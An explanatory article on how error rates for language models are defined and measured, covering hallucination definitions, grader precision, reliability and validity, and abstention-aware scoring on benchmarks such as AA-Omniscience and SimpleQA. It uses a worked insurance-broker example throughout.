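# Measuring hallucination, harmful output and output-format errors in language models

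## What does an error rate for a language model measure?

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, according to how likely each piece is to follow what came before. Businesses use them to answer questions, summarise documents and fill in records for other software. Sometimes the output is wrong. It may contain a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact (researchers disagree about how strict that definition should be). It may be harmful, for example by being abusive or by helping someone plan a crime. Or it may not follow the format that the receiving software needs in order to read it.

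An error rate for one of these faults is the number of errors divided by the number of outputs. Both numbers depend on the tester's choices, so two careful testers can report quite different rates for the same model.

### One letter, three errors

Take an assistant that an insurance broker might use. It reads a letter from an insurer and returns a short record with the claim number, the amount the insurer will pay and a sentence of explanation. The record has to be in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for structured data. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the internet standard for JSON, defines an object as a pair of curly brackets around zero or more name/value pairs, with a colon after each name and a comma between one pair and the next. Suppose the letter concerns claim HX-20417 and offers £1,240 for water damage to a kitchen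 floor. A correct record would be:

```
{"claim_number": "HX-20417",
 "amount": 1240,
 "explanation": "The insurer will pay for the water damage to the kitchen floor."}
```

If the amount were instead 1850, a figure that appears nowhere in the letter, the record would still be valid JSON, because the grammar covers brackets, commas and quotation marks, not whether the amount is correct. The invented amount would go straight into the broker's accounts.

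If the record has the right amount but is missing its closing curly bracket, a person can still read it easily. A strict parser, however, rejects it, and the broker's system gets nothing. (A parser is the software that turns JSON text into data.) A lenient parser might accept the record, because the JSON standard requires parsers to accept all text that follows the grammar and permits them to accept some text that doesn't. So even the rate of format errors, which seems mechanical to count, depends on the parser the tester picks.

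In the final case, the record has its bracket back, but the explanation ends with "you pathetic idiot". The software can read the record and the amount of money is correct, but the explanation insults the customer.

The faults are logically independent, meaning that each can occur without the others and they can occur in any combination. Only a count can show whether they are also statistically independent, since a long and badly scanned letter might cause errors in both the amount and the brackets. But logical independence is enough to rule out the common shortcut of treating records that parse as evidence that their amounts are right. Even if every record parses, any number of the amounts could still be wrong.

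It is also a reason to be wary of a single total. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the ordinary error rate as an estimate of the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the output differs from the right answer and 0 when it matches. The survey criticizes this rate for combining systematic bias, random variation and real ambiguity in the task. The rate also combines invented amounts with missing brackets, so a developer who sees only the total doesn't know which to fix.

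### The parts of a rate

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides any test of a language model into three steps: selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. A slightly finer breakdown helps for error rates: the requests, the model's settings, the unit, the grader, the numerator and the denominator.

The requests come first because they limit what the rate can measure. The broker might test the assistant on 200 letters from last month's post, or on 200 cleanly typed samples from the vendor. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers of AI systems should first specify the population they care about and then a sampling design, meaning a rule for picking cases from it. Those two decisions determine whether the result applies beyond the test cases. The error rate on typed samples may be a very poor guide to the error rate on creased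 letters photographed on a phone.

A model's error rate depends on the settings used in the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, lists what testers should record. The list includes the temperature (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of text), how much reasoning the model does before it answers, whether safeguards are on, and which company serves the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. Even at a temperature of zero, the output still varies somewhat, for example because of how a provider processes requests in batches.

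The unit can be a claim within an answer, a field in a record, a whole response or a whole conversation, depending on what the tester counts. Suppose the assistant processes 200 letters and returns one record of three fields for each. Twenty records don't parse, though a person reading them would find every value correct. Of the 180 that parse, 12 have a wrong amount and no other fault. Each of the following rates is correct for these results.

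| What the tester counts | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts, out of all requests | 12 | 200 | 6.0% |
| Wrong amounts, out of readable records | 12 | 180 | 6.7% |
| Wrong fields, out of all fields in readable records | 12 | 540 | 2.2% |
| Requests with either fault | 32 | 200 | 16.0% |

If the broker works through ten letters in one conversation, and wrong amounts occur at random in 6% of records, then about 46% of conversations contain at least one wrong amount. All of these figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2.2% even if a dissatisfied customer correctly reports 46%.

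Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a grader decides that the model produced the harmful output sought. One study had reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival. Extra tries alone can greatly increase the rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on Meta's older Llama 2 models, the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, while the rate that counted any success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose.

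The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output contains an error. A parser can detect the missing bracket. A grader needs the letter, or a trusted note of what it offers, to catch the invented amount. Deciding whether an output is abusive takes judgement, and people's judgements differ. Testers often use another language model as the grader, and NAAIMES advises them to check it against human judgements on a representative sample of outputs.

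### The quantity behind the number

Together, these choices fix the estimand, the exact quantity that a test is meant to estimate. For the broker it might be "the share of insurers' letters arriving over the next three months for which the assistant, at its current settings, returns an amount different from the one in the letter". The 6% from 200 letters is an estimate of that share. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with medical trials. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however large the samples, because the two survival rates estimate different quantities.

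Even a simple percentage score on a fixed set of questions can be used to estimate more than one quantity. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only one of many possible selections of questions. In *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A broker choosing an assistant for next year's letters would want the generalized figure.

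Graders make mistakes as well, and a few terms describe them. Prevalence is the true share of outputs that contain the error. The true positive rate is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really do contain an error. Suppose an automatic grader checks the amounts in 1,000 records, and the broker's staff have separately established which ones are wrong:

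| | Amount wrong | Amount right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the record | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Grader does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The true positive rate is 45 in 50, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 95 in 950, or 10%. That sounds like a decent grader. Yet its precision is 45 in 140, about 32%, so two out of three flags are false alarms. And a tester who simply reports the share of flagged records will announce an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the truth. (Statisticians can correct for this if they know the grader's two rates well enough.)

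Precision depends on how common errors are, as well as on the grader. If half of the 1,000 amounts were wrong, the same grader would flag 450 real errors and 50 correct records, and its precision would be 90%. A precision figure from a test set full of errors therefore won't apply to a product where errors are rare.

Which mistake is worse depends on the use. NAAIMES gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer who fears missing a strong candidate will want high recall (the true positive rate), while one who mainly wants to keep out unqualified people will want high precision.

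### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what the tester takes it to measure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, illustrates the difference with household instruments. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever steps on it is perfectly reliable, but it is completely invalid because its reading doesn't depend on the person's weight.

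Their formal definition starts by splitting each observed score X into a true score T and an error E. T is the average that the model would get over many imagined repetitions of the test. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If scores across models have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and reliability is 0.9, the typical error in any one score is 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6 points. The sources of E include randomness in the model's output, the wording of the prompt, the choice of test items, disagreement among graders and unannounced changes to the model.

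The name "true score" is slightly misleading, because it means only the long-run average of this particular measurement. Any constant bias is therefore included in T, and repeating the measurement won't reveal it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, makes the same distinction, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

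Suppose the broker's grader is a script that compares the amount in each record with the first sum of money in the letter. In many letters the first sum is the excess, the part of the loss that the policyholder pays. The script will produce the same error rate every time it runs on the same records, but the rate will be wrong. Testing ten times as many letters would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Truong and Koyejo use a demanding test of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the scores. The script fails this test because its results depend heavily on how insurers lay out their letters.

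A poor definition can also make an error rate invalid before anyone builds a grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable output as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition without mistakes, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Real cases are harder to spot. Wallach and colleagues describe measurement as moving from a broad concept to an explicit definition, then to instruments such as guidelines and graders, and finally to numbers. In their example, the concept is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose which groups to cover and count particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, but leave out common slurs. Even if the team counted those patterns perfectly, the rate would be too low because the definition is incomplete. Wallach and colleagues add that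 a measurement that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. A list of insults that works well on the broker's English letters could miss most of the abuse in Polish ones.

### Keeping the grader apart from the validator

An output-validation layer, or validator, is software that checks each model output before the user sees it, then passes, blocks, repairs or regenerates it. It is meant to reduce the errors that reach the user, so a test of it compares error rates with and without the layer.

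The grader in that test has to be separate from the validator. Suppose the broker uses the automatic grader from the table of 1,000 records as a validator that blocks whatever it flags. It blocks 140 records and delivers 860, of which 5 still have a wrong amount. If the tester then runs the same grader on the delivered records, and it gives the same results as before, it will flag none of them, so the measured error rate will be zero. The true rate among delivered records is about 0.6%. The test also leaves out the 95 correct records that the validator withheld.

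Using separate models to select and grade responses may not be enough if the models are similar. In their experiment on repeated responses, Chouldechova and colleagues compared using one model to both select and grade the top response with using a second model to select it. The second model lowered the measured success rate only modestly. But it had the same kind of training as the grader, on different data from the same source, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes. The small difference is therefore only weak evidence that using one model for both jobs is safe.

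Test cases for tuning and for measurement also need to be separate. NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to use different data for this than for their final results, and counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. Likewise, if the broker tunes a validator on one batch of letters, the error rate should come from another batch.

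## What counts as a hallucination?

If the broker's assistant writes £1,850 when the letter offers £1,240, almost any researcher would call that a hallucination. Researchers disagree about other cases. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

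Definitions of hallucination differ mainly in what the output is compared with and whether an error still counts if it is expressed with uncertainty.

### Comparing the output with a document or with the world

According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" first meant a machine translation unrelated to its source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then widened the term. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was true. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues made it standard to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from the source and may or may not be true.

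*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. Adding the vaccine's price, which the article doesn't mention, would be an extrinsic hallucination, even if the price were correct.

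These definitions concern faithfulness, meaning agreement with a document the model was given. But people also ask models questions without supplying a document, so researchers extended the term "hallucination" to cover failures of factuality, meaning agreement with what is true in the world. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that repeats a document's mistakes is faithful to the document but makes false statements.

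Liu and colleagues try to fit all of this into one formula. The tester specifies a reference world (such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page), which part of it the model had access to, and a conflict policy that decides which source takes precedence when two disagree. A function T then labels each claim c in the answer to a request x as true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. In the Holmes example, the answer is a hallucination only if the passage takes precedence over real-world facts.

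This checklist is useful, but it doesn't fully cover the older definitions. The vaccine's price would be classed as unknown, not false, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination, though it would under Maynez and colleagues' definition. A tester could remove this difference by treating anything missing from the source as false.

### Comparing the output with the training data

In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating factual errors as hallucinations. They compare the output only with what the model had access to. In their scheme, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and is neither supported nor refuted by the input. An intrinsic hallucination either contradicts the input or says something the input doesn't support. The vaccine's price, which Ji and colleagues class as extrinsic, is therefore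 intrinsic in this scheme. Anyone comparing two "extrinsic" rates needs to check which definition each tester used.

In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers, in late 2024, that the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted them since, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. In another example, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. This counts as a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

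One argument for separating hallucination from factual error is that facts change and people dispute them, whereas a given model's training data and input are fixed. Another is that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while giving it search results adds to what it knows.

Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contains, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and also ask about animals, medicines and products that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the Wikipedia assumption as a documented approximation, which seems fair.

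A more basic problem is that Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, and the public web contains many false statements. They accordingly class TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat human misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. This definition may suit a developer who wants to know whether training worked, but a customer who is told a popular myth is misinformed whether or not it counts as a hallucination.

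### Counting only confident errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. By this definition, a wrong date would be an error but not a hallucination if the model had introduced it with "I'm not sure, but it may be".

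Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend the strict view on practical grounds, because models are not good enough at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. In a simulation with a confidence signal about as good as published ones, declining to answer often enough to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. Hedging would let the model keep those answers and still warn the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, add that a hedged error that the reader discounts differs from a confident one that the reader acts on, though the usual schemes give both the same label.

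The most detailed version comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They take a question with a known answer, put it to the model in its original wording, and then ask it again under a set of test conditions V(Q). These combine paraphrases that add no hints with different instructions and different settings for randomness. Each response is either correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed wrong answer. If the model gets the original wording right, there is nothing to classify. Otherwise the question gets one label, based on all the responses including the original:

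- **Semantic illusion:** at least one response is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no response is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty.
- **Confabulation:** every response is a committed wrong answer.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. Suppose a model says that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch*. If it correctly names George Eliot when the tester rewords the question, the error is a semantic illusion. If it names some wrong author every time, the error is a confabulation. (The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say two, though they know that it was Noah's ark.)

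Rewording a question tests whether the model can reach the fact at all. One correct answer shows that it can, but after a run of wrong answers, another paraphrase might still work. Adding paraphrases can therefore reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

The bound may be quite loose. For a typical semantic illusion, the two models studied most closely answered correctly on only 13% to 17% of phrasings. If each phrasing independently had a 15% chance of success, ten would all fail about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), and thirty less than 1% of the time. Other work suggests that models often encode facts that they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested, yet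 fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two candidate answers. About 61% of the errors in one Claude setting came on questions where the model answered correctly when asked about each underlying fact separately.

Kim and colleagues recommend only about ten paraphrases because adding more changed the labels little. They drew subsets from a pool of 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the whole pool. With ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached about 0.8. That is enough for comparing rates across many questions, but not for being sure about any single question. A cleverer rewording outside the pool might also have worked.

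The choice of instructions matters far more. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of errors that counted as hallucinations dropped from 98% to 68% for the same models. The share of questions that the models never answered correctly barely changed (38% and 36%), so a tester who wants a bound on inaccessible knowledge should add confabulation and expressed uncertainty.

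The scheme also labels questions rather than individual answers, which has odd results. If a model says "I don't know" to the original wording but answers a paraphrase correctly, the question is a semantic illusion and counts as a hallucination, though the model never said anything false. If the model confidently gives a wrong answer to the original wording, then says "I don't know" to one paraphrase and never answers correctly, the question doesn't count, even though the user received a confident falsehood. The labels help diagnose why a model fails, but a developer who wants to know how often users see confident errors should count those errors in the answers to the original wording.

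### What researchers have been counting

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text models from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted unfaithfulness to a source, and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. When the team surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had.

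The percentages are rough because sorting papers takes judgement. For instance, the audit lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", the definition that Bang and colleagues reject. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) supports the broad complaint, reporting that the dominant tests check whether an answer is right and ignore whether a wrong answer came with suitable doubt.

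To see whether the distinction matters in practice, Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used trivia and other factual questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty. With the plain instructions, these methods gave their highest average hallucination score to expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). A detector could therefore appear effective by flagging answers that already express doubt.

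When the labels came from the test that invited "I don't know", the same detectors missed 50% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions, but the methods varied so much that this gap is weak evidence about any one of them. The difference in correction is clearer, as the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught and under 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

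Some of that difference is expected, because a model that sometimes gets a question right is more likely to get it right on a second try. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original wording, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't use rewording.

### Objections to the strict definition

A model that began every answer with "I may be mistaken" would have a hallucination rate of zero under the strict definition, but its users would learn nothing from the warning. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues ask that a hedge reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular answer, so a tester has to measure the model's uncertainty as well as read its answer.

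The meaning of "confident" is also unclear. Kim and colleagues treat an answer as confident unless it openly expresses doubt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) instead use measures such as the probability that the model assigns to its answer. They sort hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and by how certain it is, and they still count low-certainty errors as hallucinations. A wrong answer that expresses no doubt but has a low probability is therefore confident by Kim and colleagues' definition and uncertain by the probability measure in *HACK*.

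Finally, a hedge may not help. Liu and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that misses a "Submit" button. It can honestly say that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form remains unsent. The broker has a similar problem because the amount field holds only a number. Even if the explanation says "the amount may be wrong", the accounting software will still record £1,850.

A model's confidence still matters, which is a reason to report hedged errors on a separate line instead of dropping them from the results.

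### The definitions on hard cases

The table applies four definitions to cases where they give different results. The last column applies the strict view in the way its defenders mostly test it, using questions about the world.

| Case | Unfaithful to the source | False about the world | Bang and colleagues | Confident falsehood about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True detail missing from the source | Yes | No | Yes | No |
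| Faithful summary of a false document | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outdated fact, no document | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hedged wrong answer, no document | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, if it conflicts with the training data | No |
| Invented detail in a requested story | Does not apply | Only if read literally | Only if read literally | No |

The top two rows matter most for software that checks summaries. A validator that compares each statement with the source should flag a true detail that is missing from the source and pass a faithful summary of a false document. Someone grading the same summaries against the facts would mark the validator wrong both times. The second row also depends on wording, since "the article says the Games were on Mars" is a true statement about the article.

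Most definitions of hallucination exclude fiction. If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, the keeper's name is neither true nor in the training data, but the model isn't presenting it as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates creativity from hallucination because creativity need not violate accuracy, and Yona and colleagues put creative work outside their scope. Liu and colleagues' approach is more useful here because the tester can make the story itself the reference world. The model can then invent the keeper's name, but it makes an error if it describes him as a lifelong bachelor in chapter one and a widower in chapter two.

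### Objections to the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, but a language model answering a trivia question isn't perceiving anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews proposed replacements for the term. Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the user's mind rather than in the machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan object that "bullshit" is just as human a metaphor, and they defend both "hallucinate" and "confabulate". Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too entrenched to remove.

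Replacing the word "hallucination" wouldn't settle what to count. "Confabulation", a popular candidate, already has two nearly opposite meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues, whose paper also has Yarin Gal as an author, would call such an error a semantic illusion, and they reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects.

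## How is hallucination measured in short factual answers?

The simplest test of factual hallucination uses questions that each have one short answer anyone can look up. In a closed-book test, the model gets no documents or search tool, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. A grader compares the response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade allows for abstention, in which a model that doesn't know the answer declines to give one.

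Questions with only one right answer are hard to write. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

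The test also has a fourth grade, for partly correct answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain without checking a source, the response counts as not attempted. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A hedged guess such as "perhaps 28.0" still gives an answer, so it would apparently be graded incorrect, even though it wouldn't be a hallucination under the strict definition, which covers only confident errors.

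### One set of answers, several rates

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The total number of questions is N = c + p + i + a. Testers commonly report these figures:

```
accuracy                        = c / N
wrong answers, all questions    = i / N
wrong answers, attempts only    = i / (c + p + i)
AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
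AA-Omniscience net score        = 100 × (c − i) / N
```

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. The net score ranges from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

These definitions can make the same model look reliable or unreliable. Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and it released a new version of the test in October 2026. At the top of the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of all its answers were wrong. But it failed to give a fully correct answer to only 21% of the questions, and 12 out of 21 is a hallucination rate of about 57%. (The published figures are rounded,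 so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

About one in eight of the model's answers is false, on questions that Artificial Analysis chose to be difficult. Readers might take the "57% hallucination rate" to mean that more than half of the answers are false.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with two older models from the 2025 paper. The new version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others.

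| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, attempts only | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 version) | 79% | 12% | about 13% | about 57% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025 version) | 39% | 49% | about 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 version) | 16% | 22% | about 58% | 26% | −6 |

Haiku's hallucination rate is far lower than GPT-5's because Haiku answered much less often. When either model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time. The figures for attempts leave out partly correct answers, and including them would lower the figures slightly.

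### Abstaining without knowing more

LFM3-1.7B, a small model from Liquid AI, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current ranking, at 8%. Only two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have lower rates, at 4% each. Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first on an earlier version of the ranking, at 1%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Suppose a model answers 5 questions in 100 correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gives a wrong answer to 8% of the other 95, or 7.6 questions, and abstains on the rest. Of the 12.6 answers it gives, about 60% are wrong.

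The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. The rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, although the model makes the same false statements as before. The hallucination rate is therefore useful for studying what a model does when it lacks the answer, but the share of all questions answered wrongly is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how many false answers to expect.

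The net score is harder to inflate by abstaining, but a model can still do it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models they tested in 2025.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks score accuracy alone. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

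A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results for two models on a closed-book test called SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

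The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − k(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants answering to pay only above some confidence threshold t can set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k, which gives

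k = t/(1 − t)

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but by its own formula, that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) With a penalty of 9, answering at 95% confidence has an expected gain of half a point, while answering at 80% confidence has an expected loss of one point.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions and to apply the scoring to mainstream benchmarks, not only to specialist hallucination tests. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 50%, but its instructions only ask the model to be confident. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure would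 follow those instructions but score lower than if it used the 50% threshold.

The argument shows that accuracy scoring creates an incentive to guess. Finding out how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that incentive would still require training similar models under different scoring rules.

### Choosing the penalty

A modest change in how heavily the tester penalizes wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. AA-Omniscience deducts one point per wrong answer, which gives Haiku a score of −6 and GPT-5 a score of −10. If it deducted half a point, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 to 5. The two models would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.8.

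Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and the users. They accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating them at least makes the grading objective. A company testing a model for one purpose can estimate the harm more easily. The insurance broker, for instance, could estimate what a wrong answer about a policy costs compared with a call to the insurer.

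A guess can also be useful when it is probably wrong. For a librarian looking for a half-remembered book, a suggestion with a 10% chance of being right is worth having if checking a title takes one minute and a right guess saves twenty. A penalty designed for users who can't check answers would discourage such suggestions.

Short-answer grading also doesn't capture most of the ways an answer can be partly informative. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete. Under that sorting, a date that is wrong by a day gets the same grade as one that is wrong by a century. AA-Omniscience has a grade for partly correct answers, which helps a little, but it earns zero points, the same as an abstention, so a model gains nothing by giving a vague answer instead of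 abstaining.

The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 9 and lose an average of 3 points per question. Penalizing this overconfidence is fair because it would also hurt users, but a poor score can reflect either missing knowledge or inaccurate confidence.

### SimpleQA and its repair

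Much of this approach comes from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its writers chose 4,326 short factual questions because OpenAI's models of the time got them wrong, and it grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its designers also suggested a score that penalizes wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues credit that score as the basis for their own.

SimpleQA's summary figure was an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempts. Leaving aside partly correct answers, which SimpleQA doesn't have, this works out as

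F = 2c / (N + c + i)

The F-score gives some credit for abstaining, but it can still reward guesses that are probably wrong. If a model attempts one more question and has probability q of being right, the attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever q is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.5 gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

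In 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. They found that some of the original reference answers were wrong, many questions overlapped and some topics were heavily overrepresented. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled sources that disagreed and improved the instructions for the automatic grader.

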